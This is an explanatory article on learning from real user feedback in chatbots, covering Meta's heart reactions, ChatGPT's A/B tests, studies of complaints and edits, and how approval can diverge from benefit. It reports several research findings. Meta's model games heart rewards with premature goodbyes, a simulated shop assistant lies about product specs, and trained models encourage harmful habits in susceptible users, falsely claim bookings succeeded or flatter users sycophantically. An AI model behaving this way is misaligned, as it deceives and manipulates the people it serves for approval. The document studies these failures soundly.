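Meta tested a much rarer signal in its Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to add a heart, or "Love Reaction". Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A user whose share of messages with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. However, a 10-point difference describes very unusual users, because the average share is only about 0.1%.

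The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. At one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users who like an answer probably never react to it.

Han and colleagues checked the reward model by using it to score 10 earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests. But none of those versions had trained directly on hearts, so this result doesn't show that the reward model's predictions stay accurate once a chatbot is trained to score highly on it.

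Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It used the same helpfulness and safety rewards for all three, scored by models trained on paid annotators' work, but gave the predicted chance of a heart a different weight in each. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
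|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, or 280 more per million prompts. The other 998,720 prompts got no heart, so hearts provide little direct evidence of how most users felt. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from users. The safety score fell by a similar amount for both new versions.

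Han and colleagues calculate their margins of error as if every prompt were independent. The true margins are probably wider, because one person can send many prompts and some people give hearts much more often than others. The moderate version's gain of 9.7% has a reported range of about 0.7% to 18.7%. If the standard error were 8% larger, that gain would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The aggressive version's standard error would have to be three times as large for its gain to lose significance.

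Much of the change was in tone, with the new versions more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often add a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the models learned to say goodbye too early. In one example, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

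These goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each of those replies was twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. It is much harder to decide whether a warmer tone is an improvement or another way of gaming the reward.

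Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would give an early goodbye no reward. They also found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the signal needs other checks however much weight it gets.

### ChatGPT's request to choose an answer

OpenAI uses comparisons partly to decide whether to release a new version. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a candidate model first goes through automated tests, safety checks and hands-on use by experts. OpenAI then runs an A/B test with a "small number" of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

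The on-screen text fits this purpose. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes it as "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT," followed by a question about which response the user prefers. Another post, *Stupid Feature*, reports different wording, which told users their choice would help make ChatGPT better.

A release test needs different pairs from those an exploration rule would select. To find out whether a new version is better on average, OpenAI should compare the two versions on ordinary prompts, not only on those where a reward model is most uncertain. If users prefer the new version 52% of the time, about 2,500 choices are enough to distinguish this from an even split, and a small share of a large product's users can easily provide them. But a serious fault that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000 would probably not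 appear in a sample that small. OpenAI's A/B tests also did not stop it from releasing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it later withdrew.

OpenAI doesn't say how it picks the answers or prompts for these questions. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint by one user, reports two answers that differed only in a capital letter and, on other occasions, two wrong answers. A rule such as infomax would rarely select the first pair. One user's complaint is weak evidence, but it suggests at least some of the pairs are ordinary samples.

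The complaints also show how the questions can bias the data. The user who wants to opt out deletes the chat when the question appears. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* describes columns so narrow on an iPad that the reader has to scroll sideways to see the ends of the lines in both answers. People who give up because of this don't vote, and those who click at random to get back to work add meaningless votes.

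Choosing between versions can also shape a model, even if nobody trains it on the test results. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company that repeatedly selects the version with better usage figures will end up with models that are good at retaining users. If a developer makes five versions each round that differ only by chance in how strongly they encourage people to return, keeping the strongest raises this tendency by an average of 1.16 standard deviations per round. The size of this effect in practice depends on how heavily the company weighs usage against its other tests.

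### Who takes part and what they know

None of these companies describes a rule for choosing answers based on how informative the feedback will be. They rely instead on the randomness of the model's output and on tests of whole model versions.

| Product | Source of variety | Users exposed | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Random sampling, new versions every 1.5 to 2 hours | Share not published | General terms on data use |
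| Cursor Composer | New versions as often as every five hours, A/B tests | Users of Auto, share not published | General terms on data use |
| Meta AI | Three fixed versions | At least a million prompts per version, share of users not published | None described in the study |
| ChatGPT | Candidate versions, pairs of answers | A "small number" in A/B tests | A message beside each comparison, and help pages |

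The companies may explore in ways they haven't published, but they have good reasons not to. Cursor gets so much feedback that learning from less of it may not justify the compute and time needed to generate extra candidates, especially for Tab, whose suggestions have to appear almost immediately. Deliberate exploration would be more useful for rare situations, or for a signal as sparse as Meta's hearts.

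Testing a whole version exposes users to all its faults. The model given to Meta's aggressive group scored 16% lower on Meta's own measure of helpfulness, and users got it for every question they asked, including the many whose answers would never have earned a heart. An exploration rule could have limited the experiment to chosen prompts, but Meta would then have learned less about how the version performed overall.

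The published notices are mostly about data. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may train on the prompts, code and editor actions of users who turn off Privacy Mode. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for everyone on a team, so the feedback probably comes more from individual programmers than from companies, although both presumably use the resulting models.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and that users can turn it off. But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Neither page says whether choosing between two answers has the same effect. When someone rates a reply from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation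 for up to five years, but removes the link to the user's ID before using it.

Google explains its side-by-side questions in AI Studio more directly, as "preference voting" that shows which outputs people find most helpful. Like ChatGPT's message, this tells people about the experiment as they take part. Users who see only one answer usually can't tell whether it came from a version under test, and opting out of training doesn't necessarily change which version they get.

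After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. This is practical for a model updated every few months, but Composer would need four or five announcements a day, and few people would read them. OpenAI also said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to test a model before release. Volunteers know they may get worse answers, but they may also be more experienced or more forgiving than other users, so their approval is a less reliable guide to what everyone else will think.

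## What studies of real user feedback show

Exploring is worthwhile only if users react to what they see, and most don't. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes nine weeks of logs from a random sample of 372 regular users of a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. These programmers pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 1–3% of users give this kind of feedback. Meta's hearts were even rarer, at about one message in 1,000.

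In the two-style example, showing A beside B loses 0.10 in expected reward, and one vote gains 0.13 for each later user. The system takes that loss every time it shows the pair, even if nobody votes, so the expected reward lost per vote rises as fewer users vote.

| Share of users who vote | Comparisons shown per vote | Reward lost per vote | Later users needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
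| 100% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1% (hypothetical) | 100 | 10 | About 77 |
| 0.6% (thumbs at Google) | 167 | 17 | About 130 |
| 0.1% (hearts at Meta) | 1,000 | 100 | About 770 |

The published rates are for reactions to single replies, so a question that appears on the screen may get more responses. A popular product will still have enough later users for most common requests. But the loss per vote can be much larger than in this example. The poor pair c and d from the four-answer example loses 1.73 in reward each time it is shown. At a 1% response rate, the system shows it about 100 times for each vote and loses 173. Asking more insistently also has a drawback, since Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied.

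### Who responds

Users who give feedback may be unusual. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) covers 7,601 users of a video service who could report recommendations they didn't want. About 60% reported fewer than one video in 1,000, while 4% reported at least one in 100. If everyone watched the same number of videos, the 4% reported one in 50 on average, and everyone else was in the middle of their range, that 4% would supply about a third of all the reports.

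*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation feeds, cites earlier findings that explicit feedback comes disproportionately from expressive people, and that people give it more readily for entertainment than for complex tasks. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that heart reactions clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where users bonded with the chatbot. Someone who gets a correct answer to a tax question probably leaves without giving feedback.

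When users with strong opinions vote more often, the votes can show the opposite of what most users prefer. Suppose 10,000 people see an answer in a new style, which 9,000 like slightly and 1,000 strongly dislike. If 0.5% of those who like it and 10% of those who dislike it vote, the developer gets 45 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. The style looks unpopular although 90% of users like it. Collecting more votes would reduce random noise but not this bias, so it would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

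Suppose 1 in 200 satisfied users gives a thumbs-up and 1 in 10 dissatisfied users gives a thumbs-down. A developer who knew these rates could recover the true numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users by counting each thumbs-up 200 times and each thumbs-down 10 times. But nobody knows the opinions of users who don't vote, so the developer can't work out the rates from the votes alone. The developer could offer a few hundred randomly chosen users a reward for rating answers, then compare their ratings with those of the volunteers. Side-by-side comparisons avoid the problem only if people who prefer A are as likely to vote as people who prefer B.

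Another option is to use behaviour that every user produces, such as mouse movements. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the eye movements of 59 paid workers while they questioned chatbots. In 695 tasks, the workers said which of two side-by-side answers they preferred. Reward models that used only the text predicted about 55% of these choices, barely better than guessing. A model that also used the mouse and eye data predicted 64%. The mouse data helped more than the eye data, partly because people have to scroll through long answers to read them.

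A prediction that is right 64% of the time carries about 0.06 bits of information, and the developer gets one for every comparison shown. If only 0.6% of users vote, even perfectly reliable votes provide at most 0.006 bits per comparison shown. Weak evidence from everyone could therefore be more useful for training than strong evidence from a few, as long as the errors are random. But if people linger over confusing passages and this is counted as approval, more data will repeat the mistake. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and judge every answer before asking another question, so their reading habits may differ from those of someone in a hurry.

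### What people write next

Many users who never press a feedback button react to an answer in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and gave feedback on the previous answer, for instance by asking for more detail. In another 4.8%, the user repeated the request without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

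Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 first follow-ups. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that only about 38% of all follow-ups contain criticism or praise. The small sample may explain part of the gap, but the definitions also differ. Liu, Zhang and Choi count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, while Jin and colleagues class a substantial reformulation as a new request. It is often unclear which classification is right, because someone who asks for more detail may be disappointed with the answer or may have liked it enough to want more.

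Detecting feedback automatically adds further errors. Two annotators who labelled the same conversations had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on whole conversations, finding 36 of every 100 messages with feedback and wrongly flagging about 23 others. Current models would probably do better, but the cases on which careful human readers disagree would remain unsettled.

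Nam and colleagues instead used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, to look for emotion in the programmers' turns. It rated about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, which together were over 13 times as common as thumbs ratings. The researchers had to correct for pasted error messages, which the model tended to rate negative. When two of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels but only 75% of the neutral ones. Since three-quarters of all turns were rated neutral, the method may miss more reactions than it finds.

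Complaints are far more common than praise in both sets of data. Exploration therefore offers a slightly better trade-off than thumbs ratings suggest, because a bad experimental answer is more likely than a good one to provoke a reaction. Praise doesn't always indicate a good answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

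*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes how a small model can learn from its users' reactions while screening out ambiguous ones. Another model checks whether each reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort. If the verdict is clear, that model scores the attempt from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right. This discards a lot of data, but a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one.

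Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned to make every pasta recipe vegan would annoy most people. In the study, Gemini 3 Flash classified 47.9% of the negative feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer marked 86% of a sample of its classifications as correct. A developer should therefore use roughly half of this feedback to improve the shared model, and the rest only for the user who gave it.

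### Learning from complaints

A complaint can improve later answers without the system ever choosing to show a worse one, because users complain about the model's ordinary answers. Jin and colleagues call their approach *Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction*, and one version works as follows:

1. A language model summarises what each user seems to like, based on that person's past conversations.
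2. When a user tries again with feedback, the model rewrites its previous answer in light of that feedback.
3. A reward model scores both answers with the user's summary in view, and the system discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original. A further filter removes low-quality examples.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original for a user with that summary.

A second version covers requests that nobody complained about. The model writes 64 answers, and the reward model uses the summary to pick the best and the worst for training.

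Jin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a judge based on OpenAI's o3 to compare each trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking into account the preferences the user had shown in earlier conversations.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewrites that use the complaint | 52.0% |
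| Best and worst of 64, scored without the user's summary | 47.9% |
| Best and worst of 64, scored with the summary | 51.3% |

The complaints account for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained by rewriting, and the same training without them would have produced most of the rest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test with no information about the user, the complaints made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%). In the test with user histories, rewriting gained 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. In a study of ten people, participants preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

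The experiment used a fixed set of old conversations rather than a live product. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. The complaint in each example was therefore about a different answer from the one the model rewrote, which may have made the feedback less informative.

Liu, Zhang and Choi got mixed results from a similar idea. They had GPT-4o-mini write better versions of 20,000 answers that users had complained about, then trained smaller models on the new versions without any summary of the user. One of these models was Vicuna, which has 7 billion parameters. With WildChat data, it scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when GPT-4o-mini used the complaints to write the new versions, and 6.38 when GPT-4o-mini answered afresh. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaints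 lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it scored before training. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that AI judges miss much of the benefit of feedback. They planted errors in good answers, then asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback. For example, they deleted the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account.

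| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash fixed some of the planted errors only with feedback. When a stronger Gemini model compared the corrected and uncorrected answers in those cases, it chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time, since a judge that can't spot an error unaided won't favor the answer that fixes it.

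The evidence from real complaints is weaker. An answer counted as "fixed" if an AI judge thought it dealt with the complaint, which favors answers written with the complaint in view. The judge also agreed poorly with a person on these cases, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for planted errors. So feedback clearly helps a model correct a definite mistake, but it is less certain how much it helps with the vaguer complaints that real users often make.

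The three studies are easier to reconcile if training on complaints about mistakes helps everybody, while training on complaints about taste mainly helps the person who made them. Jin and colleagues' judge had some information about that person, which the standard tests lacked. None of the studies separated the two kinds of complaint in training, so this remains a guess.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning from a user's complaint without writing a new answer. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user objects. The method calculates the probability of each token in the answer with and without the objection in the model's context, divides the first probability by the second, and uses the logarithm of the result as the training signal. If the first extra token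 had a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.06 after the model read the objection, the signal is log(0.06/0.6), or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The signal for "YES" should be close to zero. The method can therefore show which part of the answer was at fault, which a vote against the whole answer couldn't, but it relies on the model interpreting the objection correctly.

### Learning from edits

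When a language model drafts an email or a report, the user often corrects the draft before sending it. In *coactive learning*, the system treats the edited text as preferred to its own draft. The system can always show its best current draft because the user supplies the alternative for comparison.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, don't assume that the edited text is perfect. They only need it to close some fraction α of the gap to the best possible answer:

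r(edit) − r(draft) ≥ α × (r(best) − r(draft))

If the draft has a reward of 1, the edit 1.5 and the best answer 3, then α is 0.25. Dividing both sides by α shows that the draft's shortfall is at most the size of the improvement divided by α. The system showed this draft because it rated nothing higher, so any improvement also exposes an error in its ratings. This leads to the bound

average regret ≤ (average rating error + average noise) / α

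where the noise covers edits that improve the draft too little or make it worse. If the edits are reliable and the rating errors shrink as the system learns, so does the regret. The formula has no term for the number of possible answers, whereas a system that learns from comparisons has to search through them itself. But the theorem doesn't prove that a language model's rating errors will in fact shrink.

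Tucker and colleagues tested this with an algorithm called CoRLL, which trains the language model on the edits with DPO. They used models with 124 million parameters for film reviews, 7 billion for summaries of Reddit posts and 13 billion for a helpful assistant. An expert model already trained for the task simulated the users. In the main version, the expert wrote several alternatives and the simulated user returned one that was only slightly better than the draft. For comparison, they trained the same models on choices between two random samples. GPT-4 then judged the results against the untrained model.

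| Win rate against the untrained model | Slightly better edits | The same, with mistakes | Comparisons without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

Late in training, more than 35% of the noisy edits to summaries and 45% of those to the assistant's answers made the draft worse, but the final win rates hardly changed. Both models also learned from weaker edits, in which the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft.

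The advantage of edits over comparisons comes partly from the test's design. The expert writes its edits in the style the learner is trying to acquire, so each edit gives the learner text it might not have produced. A comparison only identifies the better of two samples the learner has already produced. Tucker and colleagues also chose those samples at random, so the result doesn't show that edits would beat comparisons between samples chosen by a good exploration rule.

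Real users' edits may be less helpful than the expert's. People correct names and dates the model couldn't have known, and they leave clumsy sentences alone when they are busy. They are also unlikely to replace a whole draft with a different approach, so edits may never reveal a much better one. Like votes, edits come only from people who bother to make them. An unchanged draft may be excellent, or the user may have given up on it. Rejected code suggestions are similarly ambiguous because they don't show what the programmer wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several ways of learning from edits theoretically.

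### Testing a new system on old feedback

A developer can also reuse users' reactions. If the system records the probability with which it chose each answer, the developer can use its logs to estimate how a different system would have done, without exposing anyone to that system.

Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Answer styles A and B work equally well, satisfying 90% of users with easy questions and 50% with hard ones. The current system uses B for half of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and A for the rest. Out of 10,000 questions, it uses B for 2,500 easy and 500 hard ones, and 2,500 of those 3,000 users are satisfied. B's success rate is therefore 83%, compared with 64% for A. B looks better only because a larger share of its questions were easy.

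The correction, called *inverse propensity weighting*, multiplies each result by

(probability that the new system would show the answer) / (probability that the old system showed it)

and averages over all the questions. For a new system that always uses B, each easy question answered in style B has a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, and each hard one has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The 2,250 satisfied users with easy questions count for 4,500, and the 250 with hard questions count for 2,500. The total is 7,000 out of 10,000, which gives the correct rate of 70%. The same calculation for A also gives 70%.

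If the old system never used B for hard questions, there are no results to weight. The formula counts only the 4,500 from easy questions and incorrectly gives 45%, and no amount of extra data from the same system would correct this. The estimate is nearly as bad if the system rarely used B for hard questions. If it did so for one hard question in 1,000, the logs would contain about five such cases, each with a weight of 1,000, and a single satisfied user would raise the estimated success rate by 10 percentage points.

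For language models, this mostly rules out weighting whole answers. If a new version makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more probable, the weight for that answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The method works better for choices among a few options, such as which style to use, which model should answer or which of 16 candidates to show. It also works only if those choices are partly random. Infomax doesn't choose pairs randomly, so its logs can't be used to estimate how users would have reacted to any other pair from the same candidates unless the system also picks some pairs at random.

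A reward model can estimate the value of answers that nobody has seen, as Meta's did using users' heart reactions, but it is least reliable for answers unlike those in its training data.

Weighting also doesn't correct for users' choices about whether to respond, only for the system's choices. If satisfied users rarely respond, estimates from the logs will be too low for both the old and new systems. To correct for this, the developer would need to know how likely each user was to respond, which the logs don't record.

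## When user approval is a poor measure of a good answer

Noisy votes are still useful if people tend to choose the answer that is better for them. If they tend to choose the worse one, collecting more votes doesn't help, and a system that learns efficiently from its users will start giving bad answers sooner.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulation that measures approval and benefit separately. A customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot can see their specifications. The customer rates the conversation and then buys one of the televisions or none. The benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a television without 8K. For a television with 8K, it is the price of the cheapest 8K model divided by the price paid.

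If none of the three has 8K, an honest answer leads to no purchase and a benefit of 0. A false claim pleases the customer at first and leads to a benefit of −1. Liang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on ratings given straight after the conversation, and it learned to make such claims. Ratings rose throughout training while the average benefit fell below zero. A larger Llama model played the customers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real shoppers would be fooled.

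### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Composer's invalid tool calls and the early goodbyes of Meta's chatbot raised a score without helping anyone, but the best-known case from a live product is ChatGPT's. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI, it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

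OpenAI first attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a second account, from 2 May, it described a combination of causes and called this an early assessment. The update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how the model used recent information. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

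Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a problem. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.2. The honest answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training starts to favour it.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on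 this update because it measured user approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the updated model to win.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B test results are good.

Other explanations go beyond OpenAI's. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the behaviour to overtraining on thumbs ratings and leaves out the other changes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update as a case of a model optimising solely for human approval. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) see sycophancy as a side effect of RLHF, while others see it as a deliberate decision to keep people using the product. Nothing in OpenAI's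 two accounts supports the claim that it was deliberate. Neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed.

OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later evidence makes this plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so real memories could have a different effect.

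### How much people favour agreement

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it, in three collections of human comparisons. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

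| Dataset | People judging | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that people simply reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three to a live product, has by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Its overall gap also rises from 7.8 points when little depends on the claim to 16.3 when a lot does.

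In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a classifier to find conversations that might give users false beliefs, conversations in which users handed over moral judgements, and conversations in which they handed over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample.

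### Training a model on simulated thumbs

These studies examined existing ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on ratings from simulated users to see what the models would learn. The researchers chose four situations where they expected problems.

| Situation | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
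|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | Leading the user to try it and enjoy it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the training software kept the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings. Before the next round, a method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, made the model more likely to write replies like the highly rated ones. The starting model, a Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27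 billion parameters.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy experiment with only some of the users willing to do so. The model received background notes on each user, which described these susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

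A simple case shows why training leads to this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of careful advice. Giving everyone careful advice earns 98% approval, giving everyone encouragement earns 2%, and giving each group what it likes earns 100%. In an A/B test against careful advice for everyone, the model that tailors its answers would look like a small improvement. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harm, as the trained model scored the same as the original.

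Paid raters are harder to target this way. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

As one of two main remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

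The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at detecting this behaviour. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

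The experiment shows what training can do if susceptible users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues call their setup for risky advice unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here repeats the targeting experiment with real users.

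### What a wider search finds

Exploration can make the problem worse in four steps:

1. The system writes more candidates, or more varied ones, so a rare answer that pleases without helping is more likely to be among them.
2. The selection rule shows this answer because one head ranks it first or because the heads disagree about it.
3. Users prefer it, and the heads come to agree that its reward is high.
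4. Training makes it more common, so it appears more often among later candidates.

The ensemble gives no warning of this, because its disagreement reflects uncertainty about what users will choose, not about what helps them.

The last step can be fast. Suppose such an answer makes up 1% of replies, its estimated reward is 1 higher than that of the alternatives, and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.5. The best penalised policy multiplies the answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share to 7%. If the developer then uses each new model as the reference for the next update, the share reaches 36% after the second update and 80% after the third. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the share stays at 7%.

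But a wider search can also find better corrections. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. The model corrects it in 90% of its answers, each with a reward of 1. It agrees clumsily in 9%, for a reward of 0, and charmingly in 1%, for a reward of 2. The table shows how often the highest-reward candidate agrees with the mistake.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen answer agrees with the mistake |
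|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |

Picking the highest-reward answer from a few candidates improves the answers because corrections usually have the higher reward. Picking from many makes them worse because the candidates are likely to include the rare charming answer, which has the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general rule that choosing the best of N candidates makes a behaviour more common when it is overrepresented among the answers with the highest reward.

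Another test used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing from more candidates made sycophantic answers more common on those questions and less common on the others.

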